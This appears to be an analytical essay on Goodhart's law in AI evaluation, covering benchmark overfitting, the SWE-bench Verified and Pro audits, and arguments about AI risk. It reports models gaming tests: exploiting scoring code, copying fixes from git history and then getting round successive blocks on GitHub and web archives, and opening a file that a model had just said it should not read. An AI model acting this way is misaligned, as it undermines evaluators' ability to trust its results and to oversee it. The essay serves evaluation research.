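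The number of programs that passed the held-out check hardly changed, from seven of nine to eight. Gallego emphasizes one task, in which GPT-5.5's program was 2.31 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting when the instructions disclosed that setting, but only 0.68 times as fast when they did not. This suggests that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalize. But on the same task, the programs from Opus 4.7 and Gemini failed with the setting disclosed and passed with it hidden. Each condition was run only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that disclosure leads models to write special code than that it raises the pass rate.

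Hiding a setting protects the test only if models can't predict it. Gallego recommends choosing held-out settings from outside any short public list, for example an input size that isn't a power of two. Unusual data can catch programs like Gemini's bucket method, which have no special code for particular settings.

### Is intent necessary?

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal exploits a proxy. This seems to require an agent that knows what its users want but pursues the score instead, and some evidence fits that description. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that exploited scoring code showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. In one CheatBench episode, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, but opened the file in its next action. MIRI's *The State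 of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes.

A written rationale does not prove that a model intended to cheat, because the model may regard the shortcut as a legitimate solution. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models that had cheated in the British tests said that what they had done was wrong less than half the time when asked afterward. A model that cheats in 47 percent of CheatBench cases without a reminder and 3 percent with one may also partly be misjudging what the task allows, although it may instead have learned to behave well only when told to.

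Gallego argues that selection pressure is enough to produce gaming. The clearest case is a program Opus 4.7 wrote to multiply numbers in a binary code. The model rewrote a shared routine, which made the program 2.10 times as fast on the visible configurations but only 0.34 times as fast on the held-out one, which used the routine much more heavily. The code did not check for the test settings, and the model's reasoning did not mention the held-out configuration in any of the ten rounds. The program survived because the score counted the speedup but not the slowdown. However, the second grader called this case overfit, so someone who thinks gaming requires a deliberate exploit could reject the example.

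Gallego also proves that a search can inflate a score with very little feedback. Suppose test items come in m equally common types, and a program can gain σ points on one type by giving up σ points on another. The search pairs up the types and tries a program that favors one type in each pair. If this program scores higher than a neutral one, the test must contain more items of the favored type. The final program favors whichever type is more common in each pair. On fresh items it is no better than before, but on a test with N items its expected score rises by at least

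(σ / 8) × √(m / N)

With 48 items, 12 types and σ = 50, this strategy guarantees a gain of about 3 points from six yes-or-no answers, and in a simulation it gained about 14 points on average. Like the boosting attack on Kaggle, it creates only a sample gap. The strategy is a fixed procedure that requires no understanding of the test's purpose. But somebody designed it to exploit the test, so the proof does not show that an ordinary search would find it. The evidence for that comes from the GPU experiments.

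IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training setups that models learned to exploit, for example by changing a score directly, without being told to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, found that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed coding tests very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits.

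Selection can therefore produce exploitation without intent, and what counts as "adversarial" is partly a matter of definition. The term seems most useful if reserved for cases in which an agent uses what it knows about the grader to choose its actions, whether or not it regards them as cheating. The agent that opened its colleague's file meets this definition, but the multiplication program does not.

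The label is useful mainly for predicting what will happen after someone repairs the grader, as it is with developers who compete for rank. A program that exploits a flaw only because selection favored it will lose its advantage once the flaw is fixed, at least until a new round of selection. An agent that reasons about the grader can look for another flaw during the next test. BenchJack did this when it broke most of the patched benchmarks again.

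## Two SWE-bench benchmarks and the faults that fresh tasks did not remove

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. The new tasks had leaked into training data less than the old ones, but many of their tests were faulty in the same ways, and agents could still look up the answers.

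### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair the original SWE-bench, from 2023, in which some tests rejected correct fixes and some task descriptions were too vague. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

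OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over some detail of the code. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three. A further 5.1 percent had other problems.

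Faults of this kind, which lower scores, affected 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those tasks from the description alone, even a perfect engineer would score at most 83.6 percent, only 2.7 points above the best model's 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also looked for leaked solutions. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen those tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

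The two problems interact, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the function name that a narrow test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled that Django, a web framework, had added it around version 4.1. Such unfair tests can help detect memorization, although a model could also have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes.

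An audit that starts from failures rarely finds tests that are too easy to pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that in 28.5 percent of them, an incorrect patch passed all the tests. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, models scored about 14 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. If weak tests explain the whole difference, they add about 4 points to a model's overall score. But the sample is small, and tasks with weak tests may also be easier in other ways.

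### The case for SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 tasks from 11 projects are public. GPT-5 had the highest score at the time, 23.3 percent.

To prevent contamination, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* takes its public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licenses, which require software built on the code to be open as well. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of startups. GPT-5 scored 23.1 percent on the public tasks and 14.9 percent on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 and 17.8 percent. As with the re-created image tests, the gaps could be due to contamination or to the private tasks being harder.

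OpenAI ran its contamination test on SWE-bench Pro before recommending it. It found that leaks were rarer and less serious than on the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI warned that the benchmark was "not perfect" and recommended it only until better ones were ready.

OpenAI's February post named both faulty tests and leaks as problems, but the evidence it gave for switching concerned only leaks. Scale's staff had checked the new tests for relevance and reliability, which was some reason to trust them. However, the tests again came from the history of real projects, where developers write tests to check one particular change and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

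### A training run that learned to look up the answer

The top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some scores from this period came partly from copying.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, May 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over a weekend, the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped 20 percent to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, so the team suspected reward hacking.

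Each task gives the agent a copy of the project from before the fix. The copy included the project's git history, a record of all changes to the code, which still contained the changes made after that point. The agent searched this history for words from the task, found the original fix and read it. When Poolside deleted the later entries, agents downloaded the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried package registries and web archives. Poolside did not want to cut off the internet entirely, because some benchmarks need it and searching for information is part of a programmer's job. It added an instruction not to copy solutions, which reduced the copying but did not stop it.

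Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from environments without the later history. An AI judge and human reviewers found no significant reward hacking in those runs.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied existing solutions both in benchmark runs and in their training environments. A model rewarded for copying during training may learn to look for an existing answer before trying to write one. Deleting the git history was not enough to prevent copying, because some environments also contained installed copies of the finished project.

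### What the copying was worth

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read all 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting and judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful ones. Those runs accounted for about 55 points of the model's 87.1 percent score.

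However, when Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0 percent. If the whole drop came from tasks where the model had copied the fix, it could pass about three quarters of those tasks without copying, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. Counting copied solutions therefore greatly overstates how much a score depends on copying. Rerunning the test in a sealed environment gives a better estimate, though it may still be too high if the restrictions also block legitimate sources such as documentation.

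The effect varied widely between models. Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had reported that about 25 percent of Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-bench Pro involved copying, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Both results can be true if Opus 4.6 could have solved nearly all of those tasks without copying, but Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model. Results from the Center for AI Safety also suggest that Opus 4.6 gained little from copying. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that hides the history and blocks GitHub, and gives Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7 percent, slightly above the 53.4 percent that Anthropic had reported.

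Datacurve found no copying by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Because only some models copied, the leak could change rankings as well as inflate scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June 2026 for this reason. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8, which had 73 in Claude Code. The new tasks differ in other ways too, so the change can't be attributed entirely to copying. Version 2.1 of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, uses neither SWE-bench benchmark.

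### The second audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after four and a half months, when it published its audit of the benchmark on July 8, 2026. The Stack confirmed the date in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage search for broken tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two figures.

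Most of the faults were familiar from February, such as overly strict tests and requirements missing from the description. Some descriptions were misleading. In one example from The Decoder, the task asked for one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review.

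OpenAI found faults in 16 percent of all SWE-bench Verified tasks and about 30 percent of all SWE-bench Pro tasks. The 59.4 percent figure for Verified cannot be compared with the 30 percent for Pro, because it is a share of only the 138 tasks that a model often failed. Neither audit had people review every task, so both may have missed some faulty ones.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

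Datacurve also checked the grading, using an AI judge on 30 random tasks. VentureBeat reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, with a rate of 24 percent for correct solutions that failed the tests and 8.5 percent for wrong solutions that passed. These rates appear to be shares of all runs, since they add up to about a third. If so, the tests understated the models' success rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

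METR found the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, where the unit-test score was about 24 points too high. The two findings come from different benchmarks and also rely on different standards. METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch, while Datacurve's judge checked only whether it solved the problem, so the same tests can be too lenient by METR's standard and too strict by Datacurve's.

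### What a score of 80.3 percent can mean

If 30 percent of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70 percent. The top score of 80.3 percent shows that models were passing many of the broken tasks. Let p be the pass rate on sound tasks and q the pass rate on broken ones. Then

0.7p + 0.3q = 0.803

The published score is consistent with any pass rate from 72 to 100 percent on the sound tasks. At 100 percent, the model would also have passed 34 percent of the broken tasks, and at 72 percent, it would have passed all of them.

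Weak tests can't account for all the passes on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 65.9 percent of the tasks were sound and 9.4 percent mainly had weak tests. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3 percent. The other 5 points must come from tasks whose main fault makes a correct solution likely to fail. A model might pass such a task by inferring the missing detail from nearby code, or by remembering or copying the fix. Memorization is plausible because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI mentioned evidence of it on SWE-bench Pro in its April 2026 launch notes for GPT-5.5. The engineers may also have wrongly labeled some tasks as broken.

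Much of the 57-point rise is probably real progress, since the largest effect of copying that Jain reports is 20.7 points. Better software around the models may also explain part of the rise. CAIS found that OpenAI's models scored up to 25 percent higher in Codex than with a plain command line. The score is good evidence that models improved, but it does not mean a model could correctly fix 80 percent of such bugs.

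### Scores after the repairs

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. By their classification, 403 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks had faults that made correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that made them too easy. Many of the repairs were technical changes to the grading files, so the total isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent.

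When a test checked for behavior that the description did not mention, the engineers added that behavior to the description. They did not rewrite tests to match descriptions, and they discarded tasks if the test itself was faulty. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the revised description. This is a good check of whether the description is sufficient, but not of whether it gives too much away.

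They also stopped agents from reaching the internet and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy excludes the fake software components that some agents had made outside their patch when they could not download the real ones. Dan and colleagues had earlier found that one model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds, which is close to the three quarters implied by Jain's figures.

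Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2 percent. Of 27 tasks with corrected descriptions, every configuration had failed 18 before the repair, and the leading systems all solved 15 afterward. Faulty tasks therefore caused many of the last failures on the old version. But the fixes were public before developers trained these models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet does not prevent memorization, so the 99.4 percent could still include a sample gap of unknown size.

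Writing new tasks does not guarantee good grading either. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to accept any working solution, and Datacurve reports that they accepted wrong solutions in only 0.3 percent of runs. *Veritas* (2026) applied a harsher check, removing one block of changes at a time from the reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. The two results can both be true because Datacurve examined patches that models wrote, while *Veritas* looked for any incomplete patch that would pass. If developers train models against such tests, the models may produce more incomplete patches that pass.

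### Which fault belongs where

The faults in the two benchmarks differ in the gap they affect and in whether they raise or lower scores.

| Fault | Gap | Goodhart variant | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes memorized in training | Sample gap | Causal | Raises |
| Fixes copied during the test | Proxy gap | Adversarial, or causal if training taught the habit | Raises |
| Tests that accept incomplete fixes | Proxy gap | None at first, regressional when people select by score | Raises |
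| Strict tests and missing or misleading requirements | Proxy gap | None at first, extremal near the top of the scale | Lowers |

Copying is part of the proxy gap because it also works on new tasks, as long as they come from public projects and the environment gives access to the solutions. The bad tests existed before any optimization, so on their own they are only measurement errors. They become a case of extremal Goodhart once models solve nearly all the sound tasks, because the main way left to score higher is to match details that no user asked for.

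Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a model can correctly fix 75 percent of the bugs, but overly strict tests lower its score by 15 points and copying raises it by 15. Its score is still 75, so neither error is visible. If the benchmark's operator stops the copying but keeps the tests, the score falls to 60 and becomes less accurate.

The table below lists these faults and the others that can distort a benchmark score. The last column shows how each remedy can fail when misapplied.

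| Mechanism | Check that reveals it | Remedy that works | How the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the winning score | Score the winner again on fresh items | Publish the second score | Retesting every candidate and publishing the best result brings the luck back |
| Repeated use of one test set | Compare scores on a public half and a locked half | Keep one half locked and limit feedback | Feedback on many separate criteria can reveal too much about the hidden items |
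| Memorized items | Use new items, or ask the model to recite old ones | Write new items and keep them private | Blocking the internet during the test does not remove what the model remembers |
| Practice on the test's format | Change the format, or give every model the same practice | Test on work like the users' own | New items in the old format leave the advantage in place |
| Solutions within the agent's reach | Read the transcripts and rerun the test in a sealed environment | Remove the solutions, restrict the internet and grade in a clean copy | New tasks in the same environment can be copied too |
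| Tests that reject correct work | Have engineers review failures and solve tasks from the description alone | Correct the description or drop the task | More tasks with similar tests repeat the error |
| Tests that accept bad work | Submit incomplete solutions and have experts review passes | Add better tests or expert grading | An audit of failed attempts misses the problem |
| A changed relation at high scores | Have experts judge work from the newest top models | Repair or replace the benchmark, then check again | A strong correlation among older models says little about the new ones |
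| Answers tuned to voters' tastes | Have voters compare the same content in different styles | Have the intended users judge the answers | More votes from the same kind of visitor repeat the bias |

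## Does experience with overfitting show that proxy failure is mild?

Machine learning researchers have feared overfitting for decades, yet when they measured the damage from reused test sets, they found little. Someone could conclude that Goodhart's law is nothing much to worry about either. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning has optimized proxies for decades, with great success.
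2. The measured harm from reusing test sets is small.
3. In machine learning, Goodhart's law amounts to overfitting.
4. Therefore proxy failure will stay small, show up on held-out data, and yield to more data or to regularization (a penalty on complicated or extreme solutions).

The premises mostly have different supporters. On the first premise, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the field's dominant way of evaluating models. Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must accept that benchmarks "have, in some sense, worked". The second rests on studies such as the one by Roelofs and colleagues, who found little overfitting on Kaggle.

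Looser forms of the third premise are common. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), an article on a trade site, uses "benchmark overfitting" to mean any deliberate optimization for a benchmark, which would include practicing its format. One forum commenter wrote that overfitting simply is Goodhart's law.

It is harder to find people who conclude that proxy failure is mild. Another commenter suggested that regularization might be the general solution to Goodhart's law, but people who link overfitting to Goodhart's law often become more worried. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, agrees that most AI methods optimize metrics and warns that doing so unthinkingly can cause grave harm. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who has made the best case for treating the two as the same problem, writes that the connection underlies most of his fears about AI.

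### Sohl-Dickstein's case for a single phenomenon

Sohl-Dickstein's 2022 essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, starts with an image classifier. The goal is to label new images accurately, but the classifier has to learn from other images. The usual training methods also need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which accuracy doesn't, so the proxy is a related measure of error on the training images. At first, training improves both the proxy and accuracy on new images. Later it improves only the proxy, and further training often makes accuracy on new images worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this decline the strong version of Goodhart's law and sees the same pattern in schools that teach to the test.

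Sohl-Dickstein illustrated one cause with a toy experiment that fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters could not match every point and gave a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters could match them all only by swinging wildly everywhere else. The model with 10,000 parameters matched them all and stayed smooth in between. Making a model either much weaker or much stronger can therefore reduce the damage.

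He then applies the remedies for overfitting to society. A small charge for each email would act like regularization. Quizzes at random times would add noise, so students could not cram for a known date. A ban on election news in the 48 hours before a vote would resemble early stopping, which means ending training before performance on the goal declines. Karpathy (2022), another AI researcher, praised the essay and added that "underfitting is underrated".

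The essay is persuasive about the shared pattern, which also appeared in the gold-reward experiment. But its opening example combines two different gaps. Training on one set of images to do well on others creates a sample gap, while training on a related measure of error instead of accuracy creates a proxy gap. Adding a million images would shrink only the sample gap. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the strong version of Goodhart's law is not simply overfitting, because overfitting means that performance on the proxy becomes better than performance on the goal, not that performance on the goal gets worse.

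### Special case or the same thing?

One forum user called the difference between training error and test error the plainest possible example of Goodhart's law, with a rich literature on how to control it. Another user accepted the example but objected that most of the usual solutions work only for overfitting and wouldn't help with problems such as a badly chosen target in management. In a separate exchange, a commenter pointed out that overfitting normally involves no adversary trying to break the proxy.

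A comparison with hiring, from another discussion, shows how overfitting differs from other proxy failures. If a company advertises a job more widely, its top-scoring applicant is more likely to have scored well because of luck or a quirk of the scoring. Searching through a larger set of models has the same effect, and regularization can compensate by requiring more evidence for unusual candidates. But the scoring also becomes less reliable if the company publishes its criteria or lets applicants choose which evidence to present. This can happen even if the number of applicants stays the same, so a correction for the size of the pool would not account for it.

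The argument that proxy failure is mild because overfitting is usually mild assumes that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same thing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang hold only that overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law. This weaker claim does not support the conclusion, because other instances could be severe.

### What the good record covers

Hardt's defense of benchmarks is also narrower than the first premise. He reports that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracies do not. The clearest case is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is good evidence that competition on ImageNet found better designs, but not that the scores were accurate.

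Image classification also leaves little room for exploiting the grader. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, and the grader compares it with a human's choice. Video games vary in how much room they leave. Agents trained to maximize their score in Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, learned to play well because the game offers no easier way to score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites this as a standard case of Goodhart's law. Success in Breakout would not have predicted the failure in CoastRunners.

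People also monitored and replaced the proxies during those decades. Researchers came to regard MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, as essentially solved once models reached about 99.87 percent accuracy, and they moved on to harder tests. The record therefore comes from optimization that people supervised and redirected, and it may not apply to a system that optimizes one score with less supervision.

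Hardt thinks the field may have been lucky so far, and he does not expect the record to continue automatically. Evaluators of language models usually don't know what the models trained on, and they combine many tasks into one ranking. The models are also starting to surpass the people who judge them.

The second premise is sound, but it concerns only the sample gap, and a casual observer could miss a large proxy gap. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, large models that exploit a reward rarely fail completely at the task and instead learn to look good under evaluation.

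Some failures begin only after deployment. El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticize testing algorithms on fixed datasets because a recommendation system can change what its users want. Suppose a video service tests a new algorithm on last year's viewing records, holding back a tenth of them as a check. If the algorithm makes people crave more extreme videos, neither part of the data will show it, because those viewers had never used the algorithm.

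### Stopping early needs a better judge

Early stopping works against proxy failure only if developers have a second measure that is closer to the goal than the proxy. To prevent overfitting, developers stop training when the model's performance on a validation set gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. It works because validation performance is closer to the goal than the training score is. If the grader is at fault, testing on new items with the same grader does not provide a closer measure.

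In this invented example, a developer trains a bug fixer to pass unit tests. All figures are percentages.

| Round | Unit tests, training tasks | Unit tests, fresh tasks | Maintainers' approval, fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 66 | 52 |
| 3 | 80 | 71 | 48 |
| 4 | 90 | 73 | 40 |

A developer who watches the unit-test score on fresh tasks sees overfitting grow from 2 points to 17 but has no reason to stop, because the score is still rising in round 4, even though the maintainers' approval peaks in round 2. Adding ten thousand fresh tasks would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading 73 percent.

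*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models for legal reasoning, proposes two ways to monitor such a divergence. One is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a recent stretch of training, which should fall toward zero or below as the proxy fails. The other is the regret gap:

regret gap = (gain in proxy) − α × (gain in true reward)

Here α is the slope of the proxy against the true reward in the first tenth of training, when the two should still move together. If we treat rounds 1 and 2 in the table as this early phase, the fresh-task score rises by 8 points while approval rises by 7, so α is 8/7. The regret gap is then zero in round 2, about 10 points in round 3 and about 21 in round 4.

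Both measures require the true reward, or at least a better stand-in for it. The correlation can also give false alarms, because once both scores level off, their remaining variation is unrelated noise. Simpler substitutes for the true reward have weaknesses too. For example, the same paper checks whether a legal citation has a plausible volume, year and page number for a known series of US court reports. The paper acknowledges that a model could pass this check by inventing cases with plausible numbers.

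AI judges reduce the cost of better judgments only to a limited extent. Hardt reports that when a new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best method of correcting the judge's bias is no better than doubling the number of human labels. Using several different measures can help if their errors differ. Averaging three graders with equally large, independent errors reduces the typical error by about 42 percent, but if all three overrate long answers, averaging does not remove that bias.

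Developers can also limit optimization before they know where the decline begins. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the general point that proxies are often necessary, but developers should be careful not to optimize them too much. One proposal, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the grader and gets the highest possible score. The best of 100,000 answers will almost certainly be an exploit. A random pick from the top 1 percent will be an exploit at most 1 percent of the time, because exploits make up at most a hundredth of that group. The drawback is that the quantilizer gives a weaker answer whenever the grader is right.

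### Is regularization a general remedy?

The commenter who proposed regularization as a general solution was discussing the gold-reward experiment. Someone replied that a reward model can go wrong in three ways: it may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers, it may fit its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. They added that regularization probably helps a lot, but that it fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one.

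People who rate answers sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A model trained on their ratings may then fit them better by learning the rule "sounds right to a rater" than by learning "is right", and the first rule may also be simpler. If so, a penalty on complexity would push the model toward that rule, as would more ratings from the same people. More data helps if it comes from better judges, but then the developer has improved the grader as well as enlarged the sample.

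Charles Goodhart has worked on this question himself. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, study predictions based on honest data about people who later learn how the prediction works and change their behavior. A simple version of their setting shows why a standard penalty can help. Suppose a lender scores applicants by a weighted sum of features, with weights b₁, b₂ and so on. An applicant gains one unit for each extra point of score, and raising a feature by an amount a costs ca²/2. The applicant keeps raising feature j until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at a = bⱼ/c. This adds bⱼ²/c to the score, so the total inflation is

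(b₁² + b₂² + …) / c

Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes exactly this sum of squared weights. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore find that ridge suits this kind of manipulation. Lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, fits a limiting case in which costs rise extremely steeply. But if the cost depends on the percentage by which an applicant changes a feature, standard penalties are inappropriate. In the simple version, the inflation then also depends on each feature's original size, which ridge does not account for.

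Hennessy and Goodhart propose a more direct method for cases where the costs of manipulation are known. For each possible set of weights, the lender works out how people would respond and judges the prediction on the resulting data. So a penalty works here when it happens to match the way people manipulate the score, not because simple models are better in general. Held-out data collected before the manipulation starts would not reveal the problem. A penalty against overfitting can also shrink as the lender collects more data, while the incentive to manipulate remains.

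Penalties that keep a language model close to its original behavior have a similar limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that they can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

### When a lower score is not cheating

The opposite mistake is to attribute every disappointing result to gaming. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes the conventional assumption that repeated use of a test set makes scores far too high. A reader who assumes this could easily have taken the drop in scores on the new ImageNet test as proof of it, but a difference in how people selected the images could explain the drop.

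*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a skeptical paper about AI, comes close to this mistake. It argues that once a benchmark becomes a target, the score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself". It then treats contamination as an extreme case of the general problem that a fixed test cannot show how a model will do when conditions change. That limit is real, but it also applies to a test that nobody has ever optimized for, so a failure under new conditions is not evidence of Goodhart's law. A model may also adapt to new conditions even if the test can't prove that it will.

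Chance alone can produce suspicious drops in score between two tests. Suppose 20 models each take two tests of 500 random items, and none has overfit, so each has a true accuracy of 80 percent on both. The difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A given model has about a 6 percent chance of dropping by 4 points or more, but if the errors are independent, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will. An evaluator who wants at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging any of the 20 should ignore drops of less than about 7 points.

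Changes in rank need the same caution. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Houlsby, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing different tasks can significantly change how methods compare. A model that leads on one benchmark and trails on another may simply be better at the tasks in the first.

Even a comparison with models that had no chance to prepare may be inconclusive. If a suspect model drops by 9 points and the comparison models drop by 6 on average, only 3 points remain to explain, and with 500 items per test, chance could easily account for them. Transcripts and reruns in a sealed environment give more direct evidence.

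An evaluator who treats lower scores on a harder test as proof of gaming may dismiss real progress, discard a benchmark that still ranks models correctly, or accuse a developer unfairly.

### Arguments about advanced AI

Some arguments about risk from advanced AI start from proxy failure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a term from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. If people give a powerful AI a goal U that only approximates their true values V, optimizing U tends to find places where U overestimates V. Sohl-Dickstein objects that the optimizer's curse explains why the gap between U and V grows but not why V gets worse in absolute terms. He is right about simple selection noise, under which V can keep rising as the gap widens. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs a further reason to expect V to fall.

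Maier and colleagues distinguish several sources of error. For example, a trained model falls short of its objective partly because its training data are finite, and the objective never captures everything the developer wants. They argue that either gap could lead to Goodhart's law under strong optimization. They consider a decline in the true goal a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any respect that the objective leaves out. Capable agents, they add, also tend to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Because nobody can tell in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm, they recommend limiting optimization, either by stopping early or by restricting the model's capacity.

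Maier and colleagues propose remedies similar to Sohl-Dickstein's, but their case that decline is the default is incomplete. Uncertainty about how often very large errors occur does not show that such errors are common, and the mathematical results the argument relies on cover particular distributions. The error from finite data also shrinks as the data grow, while the error from a badly specified objective does not. If developers cannot locate the breaking point, they cannot be sure that a chosen limit is on the safe side of it. They could watch for a decline as they optimize, but this works only if their judges can still recognize bad results and the damage is reversible. Maier and colleagues believe that a loss of control would be irreversible. They also acknowledge that other philosophers dispute whether AI systems would tend to seek self-preservation.

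In a forum debate about the same gap in the argument, one participant held that any difference between a measure and its target practically guarantees serious failure in a much more intelligent system. The other replied that this was only an assertion. They thought a well-meaning superintelligent system could make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, and that developers could learn about its aims from its training and internal workings as well as from its behavior.

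Kovarik (2024) raises the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the dynamics that would determine whether AI causes human extinction, but takes no position on whether it will. If so, we would expect mild results on today's benchmarks whether or not the danger is real, so these results should not change anyone's mind much. The same reasoning applies to alarming results. A bug fixer that copies answers shows that its grader was weak, but concluding from this that AI will cause extinction requires many further assumptions.

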